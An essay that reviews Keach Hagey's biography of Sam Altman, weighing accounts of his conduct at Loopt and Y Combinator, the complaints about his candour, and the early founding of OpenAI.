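# Keach Hagey's account of Sam Altman at Loopt and Y Combinator

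## The book and the competing readings of Altman's early career

Sam Altman is the chief executive of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. *The Optimist* (2025), by Keach Hagey, a reporter at the Wall Street Journal, is the first biography of him. About half of the book covers 2005 to 2019, when Altman ran Loopt, a phone-app company, and then Y Combinator (YC), a firm that invests in start-ups. Those years attract interest mainly because of what happened in 2023, when OpenAI's board fired Altman, complaining that he lacked candour, and he returned within days. Hagey found that colleagues at both earlier organisations had made similar complaints.

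### Loopt, Y Combinator and OpenAI

Loopt's app showed phone users where their friends were. Altman left Stanford University after two years to build it, and in 2005 he took it to YC. Paul Graham, a programmer and essayist, had just started YC with Jessica Livingston (later his wife), Robert Morris and Trevor Blackwell. YC is an accelerator, which gives very young companies a little money, advice and introductions in return for a small share of each. It funds and advises companies in groups, called batches, over about three months. Its partners, led by a president, select and advise the companies. Altman was a founder in the first batch, came back as a partner, and eventually took over from Graham as president. While president, he co-founded OpenAI, which began as a nonprofit research laboratory.

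| Date | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 2005 | Graham, Livingston, Morris and Blackwell start YC. Altman leaves Stanford, and Loopt joins the first batch. |
| 2011 | Altman becomes a part-time YC partner while still at Loopt. |
| March 2012 | Green Dot, a payments company, buys Loopt for $43.4 million. |
| 2014 | Altman, aged 28, succeeds Graham as president of YC. |
| December 2015 | Altman, Elon Musk and others found OpenAI. |
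| March 2019 | OpenAI sets up a for-profit subsidiary to take investment, with Altman as chief executive. He gives up the YC presidency. |
| May 2019 | A YC blog post names a new president and says that Altman is becoming chairman. Within months YC edits the post to say that he has no formal position there. |

The sale price makes Loopt look more successful than it was. Altman told the technology newsletter Stratechery, in *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*, that he was unhappy with how the company had gone. He was 28 and had a disappointing start-up behind him when he took over the most influential accelerator in Silicon Valley, so any account of these years has to explain why Graham and Livingston chose him.

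### The 2023 firing

On 17 November 2023 the board of OpenAI's nonprofit fired Altman on a video call, saying only that he had not been "consistently candid". Shakeel Hashim, in Transformer's *Book Review*, notes that in Hagey's account two senior executives, Mira Murati and Ilya Sutskever, pushed for the firing and the independent directors followed. Some of the board's grievances were specific. According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of a published excerpt from the book, Altman told the board in winter 2022 that a safety committee shared with Microsoft had approved three changes to the GPT-4 model. Helen Toner, a director, later learned that it had approved only one. Altman also personally owned OpenAI's start-up fund while saying in public that he had no equity in OpenAI, a point Hagey stressed on the podcast Keen On America. The staff revolted against the firing, Altman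 returned on 22 November, and most of the directors who had voted against him lost their seats. An independent review, later cited by OpenAI and quoted in Fortune (2024), found that the decision did not rest on concerns about product safety, the pace of development, OpenAI's finances or its statements to investors and customers. Those concerns do not include the directors' loss of trust in Altman, which was the reason they had given.

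### How Hagey reported the book

The book grew out of a Wall Street Journal profile of Altman that Hagey wrote with Berber Jin in spring 2023, some months before his firing. Altman at first resisted a biography. Ian Haworth's review in the Washington Free Beacon, *Sam Altman Has Some Unfinished Business*, quotes him objecting that a biography of one person distorts a company's history and is unfair to everyone else who did the work, and that this one was "a decade or two premature". He later cooperated, though he said he did not intend to read the book. Hagey did more than 250 interviews, speaking to relatives and former teachers of Altman as well as people who had worked with him or backed his companies, and spent hours with Altman himself.

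That access has both advantages and drawbacks. The Economist's *OpenAI's Sam Altman is a visionary with a trustworthiness problem* says the book could be called the authorised version, but is no hagiography. Its reviewer thought that both this book and Karen Hao's more hostile *Empire of AI*, published the same day, were excellent, but that Hao's had more bite because OpenAI had kept her at arm's length. Hashim reports that Hao corroborates virtually everything in Hagey's book. This supports Hagey's account of the events, but less than it might seem, since two reporters on the same story probably spoke to many of the same unhappy people.

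The book has four parts. The second covers Loopt, from 2005 to 2012, in four chapters. The third covers 2012 to 2019 in five chapters, but it is divided between YC and the founding of OpenAI. Its chapters include "Sam Altman for President", on YC, and "A Manhattan Project for AI" and "Pivoting to Profit", on OpenAI. The book therefore gives less space to how Altman managed YC's partners from day to day than the dates suggest.

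### What reviewers made of the early chapters

Hashim thought the early chapters were the point of the book. He was most struck by how little Altman seemed to change over the decades, and he praised Hagey for connecting "youthful fibs" to the much larger stakes at OpenAI. Besides the fibs, he pointed to Altman's response to privacy advocates, who worried about Loopt tracking people's locations. Hagey describes Altman "running straight at" the worry. Altman talked about the dangers to anyone who would listen, presented Loopt as the careful company, and went to Washington to suggest that lawmakers regulate the industry with Loopt's help. Hashim found OpenAI's later lobbying strikingly similar.

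The trade press also liked the book. Publishers Weekly's review of *The Optimist* presents Altman as "the ultimate comeback kid", and Kirkus Reviews gave the book a star and considered Altman far worthier of attention than most technology magnates.

Others found the same chapters slow. In *On Sam Altman* (2025), Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who writes about the risks of AI, wrote that he was bored. He found the account of Altman's childhood cursory and the Loopt story shallow and full of venture-capital jargon. He counted about a dozen places where Hagey stops for a one-page life of a minor character, and thought the detail never proved useful. Haworth called the book impeccably detailed but padded, and complained of clichés in its account of Altman's early life: the formative computer, the determined parents, the exit from Stanford. On Goodreads, the reader Mindaugas Mozūras felt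 that the book lacked a clear focus.

Häggström's most serious objection is that Altman remains opaque throughout the book, though Häggström cannot tell whether Altman or Hagey is responsible. This matters more than the jargon because people who disagree about Altman mostly agree on what he did at Loopt and YC, but dispute what he intended. A biography that reveals little of his inner life can supply evidence for that dispute but will not settle it.

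### Three readings of the same conduct

Hagey sees one pattern at Loopt, YC and OpenAI. Altman persuades people to put money or years of work into a future that does not exist yet. He dislikes conflict, so he tends to tell each person what they want to hear. Eventually some of them notice that his stories do not match, and they stop trusting him. At Loopt, in a passage that Hashim quotes, "much of the senior management" complained to the board that Altman sometimes said untrue things. At YC, Livingston felt "surprised and hurt" on learning how much time he was spending on OpenAI. At OpenAI, Murati and Sutskever went to the board.

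Hagey does not find this especially sinister. On Keen On America she described Altman as an exceptional salesman, and she regards the complaint that people hear what they want to hear from him as typical of those made about gifted salesmen. A YC partner also defended him to her, saying that he is moral and tries to do the right thing, but that he avoids conflict and "sometimes he moves so quickly that he breaks trust". The Economist's reviewer thought that Hagey "explains away" some of his behaviour in this way. Some of her own reporting fits this mild account badly. Murati reportedly told Toner that when saying the right thing failed, Altman would "undermine you or destroy your credibility", which someone who merely avoided conflict would be unlikely to do.

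Altman's admirers see the same energy as what a founder needs. A start-up begins with no product and no customers, so its founder has to believe in it before there is evidence and keep going through refusals. In the best-known version of this view, Graham said you could parachute Altman onto an island of cannibals, come back in five years, and "he'd be king". Peter Thiel, the investor who became one of Altman's mentors, told Hagey that people should treat him as "more of a messiah figure". Admirers can also point to results. Even the Economist's reviewer, who shares Hao's worries, grants that the traits that nearly wrecked OpenAI also helped it gather the money and computing power that put it ahead.

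Altman's view of himself is similar. Sataua (2026), in *Sam Altman learned at Y Combinator that powerful leaders can govern*, reports him saying that YC prepared him to handle competing demands and to accept that "we won't get every decision right". Testifying in May 2026 in a trial about his dealings with Musk, he defended himself as an "honest and trustworthy businessperson", according to an Associated Press report carried by Fortune. Both statements are weak evidence because he had strong reasons to make them.

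The harsher critics think that Altman deceives people habitually. The fullest case for this view is an investigation that Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz published in the New Yorker in April 2026. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Insiders Claim Sam Altman is Lying, Manipulative, and Untrustworthy* quotes Farrow as saying that they interviewed more than 100 people and obtained over 200 pages of documents. They also saw memos by OpenAI staff, including Sutskever and Dario Amodei, who left to co-found the rival company Anthropic. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman's trustworthiness* (2026) highlights their description of the memos as "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations". Hao had reached a similar view a year earlier, writing that Altman lied so habitually that at times he did not seem to believe himself. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing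 critic of OpenAI, wrote in *Sam Altman, unconstrained by the truth* that the New Yorker article vindicated what he had been writing since 2024.

The bluntest statement in the investigation comes from an unnamed OpenAI board member, whom John Gruber quotes at length in Daring Fireball's *Let Us Learn to Show Our Friendship for a Man* (2026). The board member credits Altman with two traits that rarely occur together: a strong desire to please people in any given interaction, and "almost a sociopathic lack of concern" for the possible consequences of deceiving them. Hagey describes the desire to please in nearly the same words, so the disagreement is over the lack of concern. Altman has conceded only the milder charge, admitting in a blog post replying to the New Yorker that he had avoided conflict, as AI Directory reported.

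The critics have less evidence for the years before OpenAI. Farrow and Marantz report that Aaron Swartz, a programmer who was in the first YC batch with Altman and died in 2013, warned friends that Altman "can never be trusted". The warning is striking because it predates OpenAI, but it is second-hand, and Swartz names no verifiable incident in the passage that Gruber reproduces. Gruber, who knew Swartz and gives his opinion a lot of weight, concludes that Altman is not a man of great integrity, but says that their article has no smoking gun.

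### What each reading predicts about Loopt and YC

If Hagey is right, we would expect the complaints at Loopt to come from people who dealt with Altman daily, and to be mostly about bad news he held back or promises that conflicted with each other. Any untrue statements he made would be ones that spared him an awkward conversation. At YC, we would expect him to put off choosing between two jobs for as long as he could, and to leave people with different ideas of what he had decided.

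If Altman's admirers are right, his false statements should have been mainly forecasts of the kind every founder gives investors and phone companies, and the people with money at stake should have kept backing him after hearing the complaints. YC should also have done well under him, and his departure in 2019 should look like an ordinary choice of one job over another.

The critics need stronger evidence: statements about present facts that Altman knew were false, that gained him something, and that he kept making after somebody challenged him. If they are right, the people closest to him should also trust him least, which is how Gruber sums up a recurring theme of the investigation. At YC, Graham and Livingston should have wanted him out because he had misled them or the partners. Graham flatly denies this.

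Much of the evidence fits all three readings. Managers everywhere complain about forceful chief executives, so the complaints at Loopt mean little unless we know what they were about, and the book's reviewers disagree on that. Hashim mentions untrue statements, the Economist's reviewer says that Altman pursued his own ideas without telling colleagues, and Publishers Weekly cites an allegation about a competitor's code. The loyalty of Loopt's investors is just as ambiguous. An admirer will see it as the judgment of well-informed people, while a critic will see another example of Altman talking his way out of trouble.

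Hindsight is a further problem. Hagey's profile appeared in spring 2023 and the book two years later, so many of the people who described Loopt to her probably did so after OpenAI's board had called Altman less than candid. Their memories of a difficult young boss may well have grown harsher as a result. A complaint made to Loopt's board or to Graham at the time is better evidence than the same complaint recalled after 2023.

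## Stanford, Loopt and the attempts to replace Altman as chief executive

### From a Stanford project to Y Combinator

Altman arrived at Stanford after the dotcom crash and, by his own account, had no plan to start a company. In an interview published by Y Combinator (2018), he said people laughed at students working on start-ups. He spent the summer after his first year doing research in the computer science department, and the project that led to Loopt grew out of that work.

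According to a chapter-by-chapter summary of the book, *The Optimist, by Keach Hagey*, Altman and Nick Sivo, who became a co-founder, worked alongside Andrew Ng's research on autonomous helicopters, which raised practical problems of sensing and location. Altman later talked with another student, Alok Deshpande, about new federal rules that pushed phone carriers to make handsets easier to locate. The Wall Street Journal's *Sam Altman's Knack for Dodging Bullets* (2023) reports that he then held up a flip phone at a campus event in 2005, said that all phones would soon have GPS, and asked anyone interested to help him work out a use for it. The result was Viendo, the app that became Loopt.

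By the time the app had customers, the story of its origin had become simpler. The San Francisco Chronicle's *Loopt lets cell phone users locate friends*, from late 2006, begins with Altman leaving a class and wondering where his friends were. Founders often simplify their origin stories, and doing so did no harm here. But people have also embellished some of the best-known anecdotes about Altman's character at 19.

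The most famous story concerns Altman's application to YC. Graham suggested that he was young and could wait, and Altman supposedly wrote back, "I'm a sophomore and I'm coming." (A sophomore is a second-year student.) Livingston later looked at the email, and in 2024 she told Altman on her podcast, The Social Radars, that he had been much more polite. He had written, "By the way, I am a sophomore, just in case some applications got confused." Altman agreed. He still went to the interview, so the story is right about his persistence, but later retellings added the defiance.

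Altman flew overnight to Cambridge, Massachusetts, slept briefly on a friend's couch and went to the interview alone. It lasted 40 minutes and was mostly brainstorming. Altman remembers having a demo, although in the book his team pitched at a Stanford business competition that weekend without one. Graham phoned during dinner to offer funding. On the podcast, Altman first recalled Graham saying that anyone who needed time to think it over would be failing an intelligence test, but when Livingston asked whether he was sure, he said Graham had put it more nicely than that.

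He accepted at once and cancelled an internship at Goldman Sachs. His friends thought this was crazy, but he could not see the risk. He expected that the company would fail and he would go back to Stanford after an enjoyable summer.

YC chose eight companies for its first batch. According to the summary of the book, Graham considered Altman's, by then called Radiate, the most promising. Hagey portrays most of the other founders as more interested in clever software than in business, and Altman as someone who already had a sense of how companies raise money and how to win over powerful adults. In 2026, the New Yorker published a secondhand account of Aaron Swartz's warning about Altman. Swartz was a fellow founder, not an employee, so his warning cannot corroborate what Loopt's managers later said about working for Altman.

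### "Stopping out" and the first funding round

That autumn the founders told their families, and themselves, that they were "stopping out" of Stanford, meaning that they were pausing their studies rather than dropping out. Hagey treats the phrase as a euphemism that everybody recognized but that made the decision easier for the founders, their parents and their investors. Altman later had a recurring dream in which he missed classes because of the company, or company meetings because of classes.

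Page Mailliard, a lawyer at the Silicon Valley firm Wilson Sonsini, urged the founders not to give up their education lightly and told them to talk to more investors before accepting the first offer of money. New Enterprise Associates (NEA), a venture-capital firm, was already interested. Its new recruit, Patrick Chung, had judged the Stanford competition. Mailliard introduced them to Greg McAdoo, a partner at Sequoia Capital. Radiate had no users, and could not get any until a carrier agreed to offer the app. According to the summary, Altman's quick, wide-ranging conversation impressed the investors more than his slides did.

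Sequoia and NEA invested $5 million between them. *Boost Mobile and loopt Launch Social Mapping for Mobiles* (2006), in the trade publication Converge Digest, gives the same figure. According to the summary, they took half the company in return, which would value Loopt at $10 million including the new cash and $5 million before it. Both valuations depend on the half share, which has no confirmation outside the book.

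Hagey regards half as an unusually large share to give up so early. Founders with most of the shares can often block their own dismissal, but having given up half, Altman probably could not have done so if his investors had united against him. He did have some influence over who those investors were. He received the largest stake of any founder, and he insisted that NEA give its board seat to Chung, who was still fairly junior, so the board that could fire him included, at least at first, a man he had picked.

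### Selling to the carriers

In 2005, carriers decided what software their phones could run and controlled the location data. Loopt needed their agreement for both, since a start-up could not yet release an app through an online store. Once it had that agreement, its engineers had to adapt the app to many incompatible handsets. During the YC summer, Altman walked around with his cargo shorts full of phones.

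Loopt was also useless to anyone whose friends did not have it. The first commercial version, as Converge Digest described it, showed the locations of people in a private network, all of them customers of a single carrier. A user whose friends all used other carriers would have seen none of them on the map. Loopt needed nearly all the big carriers before it could work as Altman imagined.

Altman first approached Sprint, where Wing Lee, an executive, at first could not believe that someone so young was the founder. Altman reassured him by proposing that users opt in before anyone could see their location. The first contract came from Boost Mobile, Sprint's prepaid brand for young people. Many Boost phones already had GPS. When Altman heard that Boost was about to choose a competitor, he identified a feature the competitor could not deliver, got his team to build it overnight, flew to Boost,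 and turned up unannounced to ask for ten minutes. Boost chose his company, which changed its name to Loopt.

This episode supports Altman's admirers better than almost anything else from these years. He was extremely pushy, but his team had built the feature he was promoting.

Boost launched the service in November 2006, free until the end of the year and $2.99 a month afterwards. InternetNews' *Sprint* reported that more than 100,000 people signed up in the first three months. Many of them must have joined while it was free, so the figure makes the service look more successful than it was. Even if all had stayed and paid, they would have brought in about $3.6 million a year, before any share for the carrier.

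Loopt's agreement with Boost was exclusive until 2007. Sprint itself then offered the app on more than 25 phones at the same price. Cingular (soon renamed AT&T) and Verizon followed. Altman had guessed correctly that signing one carrier would make it easier to sign the next.

### Why people stopped using it

Loopt found it easier to get its app onto phones than to keep people using it. The app tracked users continuously unless they switched it off. They liked seeing where their friends were but were much less comfortable being visible all the time, and according to the summary of the book, they left in large numbers.

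Helio, a small carrier that competed with Loopt, had spotted the problem at the beginning. Its similar service, Buddy Beacon, showed a user's location only when the user chose to update it. In 2006 Helio's spokesman told the San Francisco Chronicle that the company had designed it this way to give people privacy and control. Loopt responded to privacy concerns with repeated reminders, consent screens and a ban on children under 14. These made the service safer, but users still appeared on the map by default.

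Then the iPhone weakened the carriers' control over software. Altman saw this early and got Loopt a place in Apple's 2008 developer conference after auditioning in front of Steve Jobs. The book treats this as a small triumph, noting that Jobs, who had earlier called the app "weak", now said "Cool." Altman, however, told The Social Radars that he froze, got his script wrong, froze again at the end, and was sure he had ruined everything. Downloads rose sharply after the conference. But the iPhone did not let other companies' apps run fully in the background, so Loopt could not do the continuous tracking it had been built around.

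In 2009 Foursquare, whose users announced where they were by "checking in", became the most talked-about location app. Loopt copied it with Loopt Star, which failed. By 2010 Loopt was losing users.

Altman said on the podcast that, after dealing with the carriers, he never again wanted a company that depended on selling to a few others with "total control over your destiny". Levy, who attended Loopt's board meetings, remembered dull reports on carrier deals and Altman looking stressed. Altman replied that he had probably been stressed, but was also "incredibly bored".

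Mark Jacobstein, Loopt's chief operating officer, also thought the company had attacked an intractable problem in the wrong technological era, but I think this is only half of the explanation. Depending on carriers put Loopt in a bad position, but escaping that dependence did not save the company. Foursquare did well on the same new phones where Loopt was struggling, which suggests that Loopt had also misjudged what people wanted.

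### The two appeals to the board

Senior people at Loopt went to the board about Altman twice. The Journal says they asked for his dismissal both times, over what they described as deceptive and chaotic behaviour. But the book seems to describe a first complaint about untrue statements and a later call for his replacement by "a dozen of the company's senior leaders", as Hashim quotes it in Transformer. The summary puts the later appeal in spring 2009, at a meeting with the board at Sequoia, but does not date the earlier one.

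The two accounts are not independent, since the Journal is Hagey's newspaper. Still, a dozen senior people is a lot for a start-up that had 30 employees at the end, even if it was larger in 2009. According to the Journal, senior executives at one point threatened to leave unless the board removed Altman.

Altman's critics inside the company complained of dishonesty, though apparently of a minor kind. One person told the Journal that some of the untruths were so insignificant that they were like paper cuts. Critics also complained about side projects. The Journal says Altman diverted engineers to a gay dating app. The book gives a milder version, in which the product was Loopt Mix, an app for meeting people nearby that some employees privately called a "gay dating app". Critics said he had shiny-object syndrome, and thought he cared too little about profit and about the trouble his changes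 of direction caused for everyone else.

The conflict stemmed from a disagreement over strategy. Loopt had a second business, a service that made it cheaper for carriers to locate phones, which was one of the company's few sources of dependable revenue. Some engineers wanted to build the company around it and eventually sell for a respectable price. Altman and his investors refused because they did not think it could become very big. So when managers told the board that Altman was neglecting the business, they were partly asking the investors to abandon a plan they shared with him.

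Publishers Weekly gives a different reason for the revolt, saying in its review that Altman nearly lost his job over allegations that he helped former colleagues illegally reverse-engineer a competitor's code in 2009. The book covers a dispute of this sort, but the summary describes it more cautiously. Two former Loopt employees had started AdWhirl, a mobile advertising company. AdMob, a larger advertising firm, accused AdWhirl of improperly taking code from AdMob's software tools, which the two had worked with at Loopt. Altman was close to one of them, so colleagues became suspicious of him too. He denied knowing about it beforehand. Sequoia helped arrange a deal that settled the matter, and AdMob bought AdWhirl.

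The dates also make AdWhirl unlikely to have been the main cause. PocketGamer.biz's *Mobile ad provider AdMob snaps up fast growing iPhone rival AdWhirl* says that the company launched in April 2009. If the second appeal took place that spring, the dispute was at most a few months old, whereas the complaints about truthfulness went back to the earlier appeal. The dispute probably made existing distrust worse. These accounts don't establish that Altman helped anyone take code.

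Jacobstein explained the untruths more sympathetically. Sequoia had helped bring him in as one of the "adults in the room", so he had watched Altman closely. He told the Journal that when Altman imagines something to be true, "it sort of becomes true in his head". He called this an extraordinary trait for people with very ambitious plans, but said it might lead someone to stretch, which can make others uncomfortable.

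This explanation fits a founder who tells a carrier that a feature is practically ready, or who talks about a future market as though it existed. It fits less well with small untruths about everyday matters. Those are also hard for Altman's harshest critics to explain, since a calculating liar would presumably save his lies for things worth lying about. I suspect Altman was careless with the truth in a way that wore down the people around him. But nobody has published the actual statements, so we cannot tell carelessness from deceit.

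People familiar with Altman's thinking told the Journal that he recalled no employee complaints beyond the normal annual review of the chief executive. A request from a dozen senior colleagues for his removal would be hard to mistake for an annual review. The directors may have softened the message when they passed it on, or Altman may have been playing down the complaints.

### Why the board kept him

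Sequoia's stated reasoning was fairly conventional. According to the summary of the book, the directors saw Altman's blind spots but believed that replacing a founder at that stage usually destroys more value than it creates.

McAdoo, who sat on Loopt's board, had another reason. Altman had introduced Sequoia to Graham and become its main link to YC, and Sequoia later invested in YC itself. Altman also worked as a scout for Sequoia, finding young companies for it to back. He helped it make its first investment in Stripe, the payments company, which became one of the most valuable start-ups in the United States.

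The board's loyalty to Altman is weaker evidence for his admirers' view of him than it seems. The directors could have believed every complaint about him and still kept him, because his value to Sequoia no longer depended on how well he ran Loopt.

### The sale to Green Dot

Before the 2008 financial crisis, Facebook floated an offer of around $150 million for Loopt. Altman turned it down because he wanted to build a large independent company. Green Dot (2012) announced it would pay $43.4 million, less than a third of that amount. The price included about $9.8 million for retaining key employees, which left $33.6 million.

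Primack (2012), in *M&A*, reported that Loopt had raised more than $30 million from investors. After about six years, the shareholders as a group got back roughly what the investors had put in. This was a poor result for venture capital, where a few large successes have to make up for many failures. The managers who had wanted a modest, profitable business look wiser in hindsight, although nobody knows what that business would have sold for.

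Even this price may owe something to Altman's connections. The Journal says that Loopt struggled to find buyers until Michael Moritz, who led Sequoia and personally advised Altman, helped arrange the deal. Sequoia had also invested early in Green Dot. Green Dot did not necessarily overpay, since it wanted Loopt's patents and programmers for its own mobile products and planned to turn Loopt's office into its Silicon Valley hub.

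Green Dot had little use for the app. Ohanian (2012), in *Loopt (YC S05) acquired by Green Dot for $43.4M*, wrote that Loopt's products would shut down and its 30 employees would become Green Dot's mobile team. If all 30 had shared the retention money equally, each would have received about $327,000. Altman, who would be running YC two years later, said in the announcement that he and his team looked forward to helping reshape banking.

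## Paul Graham's mentorship and Altman's presidency of Y Combinator

Loopt's poor result did Altman little harm at Y Combinator, because Graham's high opinion of him had never depended much on the app.

### What Graham taught and what he praised

Graham's main rule for founders was to make something people want. In *The Hardest Lessons for Startups to Learn*, he wrote that the recipe he repeated most often was to get a first version out fast, then improve it based on users' reactions. Loopt could hardly do this while carriers controlled what ran on their phones.

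YC also taught programmers how to deal with investors. In *The Hacker's Guide to Investors*, Graham (2007) called this probably the second most important thing YC did. Altman told The Social Radars that Graham warned him early on he would have to get good at business, not just write software. He was "eager to please" and ready to do whatever the adults said, and he thinks he learned a surprisingly large share of what he knows about business that summer.

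The remark about the cannibals comes from an essay on raising money, *A Fundraising Survival Guide*. Graham (2008) explained that investors like founders who look as though they will succeed without them. Most start-ups have to show this by earning enough to cover the founders' living costs. Graham wrote that Altman could convince investors without being profitable, and added that he himself lacked Altman's deal-making ability. He was praising Altman's toughness and skill with investors, and did not discuss whether people could trust him.

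Graham began the same essay by calling fundraising the second hardest part of a start-up, after making something people want. Loopt's history fits this ranking, since Altman excelled at raising money but the company still failed to make something people wanted.

In 2009, Graham named Altman one of the five most interesting start-up founders of the previous 30 years, on a list that included Steve Jobs and Google's founders, according to *Meet Y Combinator's Bold Whiz Kid Boss* (Ankeny, 2015). That same year, a dozen of Loopt's leaders asked the board to replace Altman. Both judgments could be sound, since Graham advised Altman and the Loopt leaders worked for him.

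Gruber (2026) cites YC's stake in OpenAI as a reason for caution about Graham's current statements on Altman. Graham's early praise predates that stake by years, but YC owned a small share of Loopt, and Graham had good reason to talk up a founder he had funded.

### What Altman gave YC in return

Altman helped YC long before he had a title there, and not only by connecting it to Sequoia. Carolynn Levy, who had been his lawyer at Wilson Sonsini, later joined YC and now hosts the podcast The Social Radars with Livingston. Livingston said on the podcast that YC always put Altman in charge of advising later batches on fundraising. Altman also looked for promising founders and persuaded them to apply, because he thought he could help most that way.

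From 2011 he did this work as a part-time partner. Hagey portrays him very differently in this role than as a manager. Founders thought he was quick and lucid, and he was good at helping them with their metrics, pitch and fundraising. He spent long hours advising Patrick Collison of Stripe, including on how to handle Thiel and other powerful investors.

Founders at Y Combinator came to Altman with a problem, got an answer and went back to their own companies. They didn't have to build whatever he had thought of that week, as Loopt's engineers did. His success as an adviser is therefore weak evidence against the complaints from Loopt.

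### The handover in 2014

According to the book, after the sale to Green Dot Altman travelled, read, meditated, tried psychedelics under guidance and thought about starting another company. In *Sam Altman for President*, Graham (2014) announced on 21 February that Altman would lead YC from the next batch. Graham had begun recruiting Altman when he became available in 2012, and it had taken more than a year.

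Graham handed over YC mainly because he thought it needed to grow. He argued that starting a company was becoming normal, so there would be many more start-ups in ten years, and YC would have to grow in proportion to fund them. He did not think he was the best person to grow it. He and Livingston considered Altman the best suited for the job of everyone they had met in nine years, and Graham went to him for a second opinion on hard problems.

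Graham also vouched for Altman's character, calling him "fearsomely effective and yet fundamentally benevolent". This was a bigger claim than his remark about the cannibals, because Graham called benevolence essential in an early-stage investor and was publicly staking YC on his belief that Altman had it.

According to the book, Altman's appointment stunned many founders, who had come to YC for Graham and knew Altman mainly for Loopt. Altman had hesitated because he still thought of himself as a founder and was wary of becoming merely an investor. A year later he told Ankeny he had decided YC would matter more than any single company he could run. The book adds that he and Thiel bought part of Graham's stake in YC, so he became an owner as well as its president.

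Graham planned to keep advising start-ups but withdrew from management. In 2015 he said by email that he was no longer involved in YC's day-to-day operations, according to Xconomy's *Y Combinator, AngelList, Techstars Shake Up VC World With Big Funds*. After that, much of what he knew about how Altman ran YC must have come from other people.

### Bigger batches and harder technology

Altman expanded YC, as Graham had hired him to do. In July 2014, Altman (2014) reported in *YC Portfolio Stats* that YC had funded 716 companies in nine years, with 85 in the current batch. The winter 2015 batch had 114, about a third more. By October 2015 he expected YC to fund its 1,000th company before the end of the year. He wanted YC to invest ten times as much money within a decade, and he later told the economist Tyler Cowen, in Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Loving Community, Hating Coworking,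 and the Hunt for Talent*, that YC would someday fund all the good companies in the world.

Altman also went out looking for companies. Livingston remembers that she and YC's other founders could barely keep up with the applications that arrived unprompted. Altman thinks Graham did some recruiting, but agreed that Graham, unlike him, never visited companies. Altman was excited about nuclear fusion and visited all the private fusion companies. By his account there were only four, probably counting just those in the United States. He thought Helion was by far the best and brought it into the summer 2014 batch. Ginkgo Bioworks, which engineers microbes, joined the same batch.

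Thiel had persuaded Altman that technology outside software was stagnating, and the book presents the move into energy, biotechnology and robotics as his attempt to change that. YC hired a part-time biotechnology partner, learned the field and began to fund many companies in it. Software still dominated, with hardware companies making up about 15 per cent of the winter 2015 batch. Only two of the 85 companies in the July 2014 figures were nuclear energy companies.

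Some of the changes were experiments. In May 2014 YC invested in Quora, a question-and-answer site far older than its usual start-ups, and put it in the summer batch. In *Quora in the next YC batch*, Altman (2014) wrote that YC might never do this again and would leave Quora out of its portfolio statistics. Counting Quora would have made those statistics look better, so excluding it is a small point in favour of his candour. Quora's chief executive, Adam D'Angelo, later joined OpenAI's board and voted to fire Altman.

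### Later-stage investing and the research arm

YC had traditionally left later funding to other investors. In October 2015 it launched the YC Continuity Fund, worth $700 million according to Entrepreneur's *Y Combinator Creates New Fund to Invest In Its Later-Stage Companies*. Altman hired Ali Rowghani to run it.

If YC used the fund to invest again in some of its companies but not others, outsiders would see that as a bad sign for the others, since YC knew these companies better than anyone. Altman (2015) wrote in *YC Continuity* that the fund would avoid this by investing in every YC company at every round that valued the company below $300 million, buying enough shares to keep YC's percentage the same. It would not back companies from outside YC, and it would let other firms lead early rounds.

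Hagey nevertheless sees a tension, because Graham had set up YC as an alternative to conventional venture capital and Altman was making it more like a conventional venture firm. Altman said founders had asked for the fund. It could keep more of the gains when a company did well, but it also gave YC another business to run.

A week earlier, Altman had announced a research laboratory. In *YC Research*, Altman (2015) argued that start-ups are poorly suited to work with a very long time horizon, or to technology that no single company should own. The laboratory would be a nonprofit, and he would personally give it $10 million. It would begin with one group, which he hoped to announce within a month or two.

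YC Research's other projects included studies of basic income and city design, and HARC, a computing group inspired by the computer scientist Alan Kay. According to the book, HARC was short of money and faded as Altman's interest shifted to AI. In 2020, YC Research became OpenResearch, an organization independent of YC, which continued the basic-income work as a study of unconditional cash payments.

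### How OpenAI began inside YC

On 25 May 2015, Altman emailed Musk to ask whether YC should start a "Manhattan Project for AI". He doubted that anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and thought it would be better if someone other than Google developed it first. About two weeks later, *Sam Altman Investing in 'AI Safety Research'* (Galef, 2015) quoted him predicting that AI would probably end the world but that there would be great companies in the meantime.

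The Decoder, a technology news site, describes an email in which Altman proposed starting with up to ten people in a spare building in Mountain View, where YC had its headquarters, and a board of five that would include himself and Musk. He wanted to keep researchers' pay separate from what they built, which YC made possible because they could own a share of its start-ups instead. His team put together a package with a base salary of $175,000, the title of part-time partner at YC, and 0.25 per cent equity in each batch.

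YC also contributed people to OpenAI. Trevor Blackwell, a co-founder of YC, was a founding member, and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's first chief technology officer, came from Stripe. A draft of the launch announcement called the project "YC AI". The final announcement, published on 11 December 2015 and reproduced by the Future of Life Institute (2015), called it OpenAI and listed Altman and Musk as co-chairs. Donors including Livingston, Thiel and YC Research had committed a total of $1 billion, though OpenAI expected to spend only a tiny fraction of it in the next few years.

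People disagree about why OpenAI was a nonprofit. Altman told The Social Radars that the founders expected mainly to write papers, and that a nonprofit suited a research laboratory with safety concerns. In the book, Graham suggests a more practical reason, that Altman was still running YC. Michael Moritz of Sequoia thought the structure was alien to Altman's nature.

Graham's explanation is plausible, since a YC president who founded an ordinary company would have had to explain why he was not working full time for YC. But it doesn't rule out Altman's explanation. In an email that OpenAI later published, Altman proposed bylaws requiring the board's consent to release any technology that might endanger humanity, so safety had some part in the design from the beginning.

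### What founders gained

Altman's supporters have a good case that he could expand YC, because its batches grew, but larger batches don't show whether he chose companies well. YC's companies were together worth more than $30 billion in 2015, but YC had funded the three worth more than $1 billion each (Airbnb, Dropbox and Stripe) under Graham. Altman himself warned that intermediate valuations "aren't worth very much".

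The evidence that Altman helped individual founders is stronger. Tracy Young, who ran the construction software company PlanGrid, told Ankeny that Altman understood her business instantly and saw problems more simply than other people did.

Altman also fought investors on behalf of YC founders. He told The Social Radars that this was the most emotionally draining part of the job and took up a shocking amount of his time. Investors usually backed down because they did not want to fall out with the whole YC community. The worst case he could remember involved Parker Conrad, the founder of Zenefits, who was in a bitter legal dispute with his successor there, David Sacks. The YC partners agreed that Altman should talk to Marc Andreessen, whose firm had invested in Zenefits. Conrad has named Altman as one of his biggest supporters and said the trouble stopped after that conversation, though Altman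 thought it might have gone on for a while.

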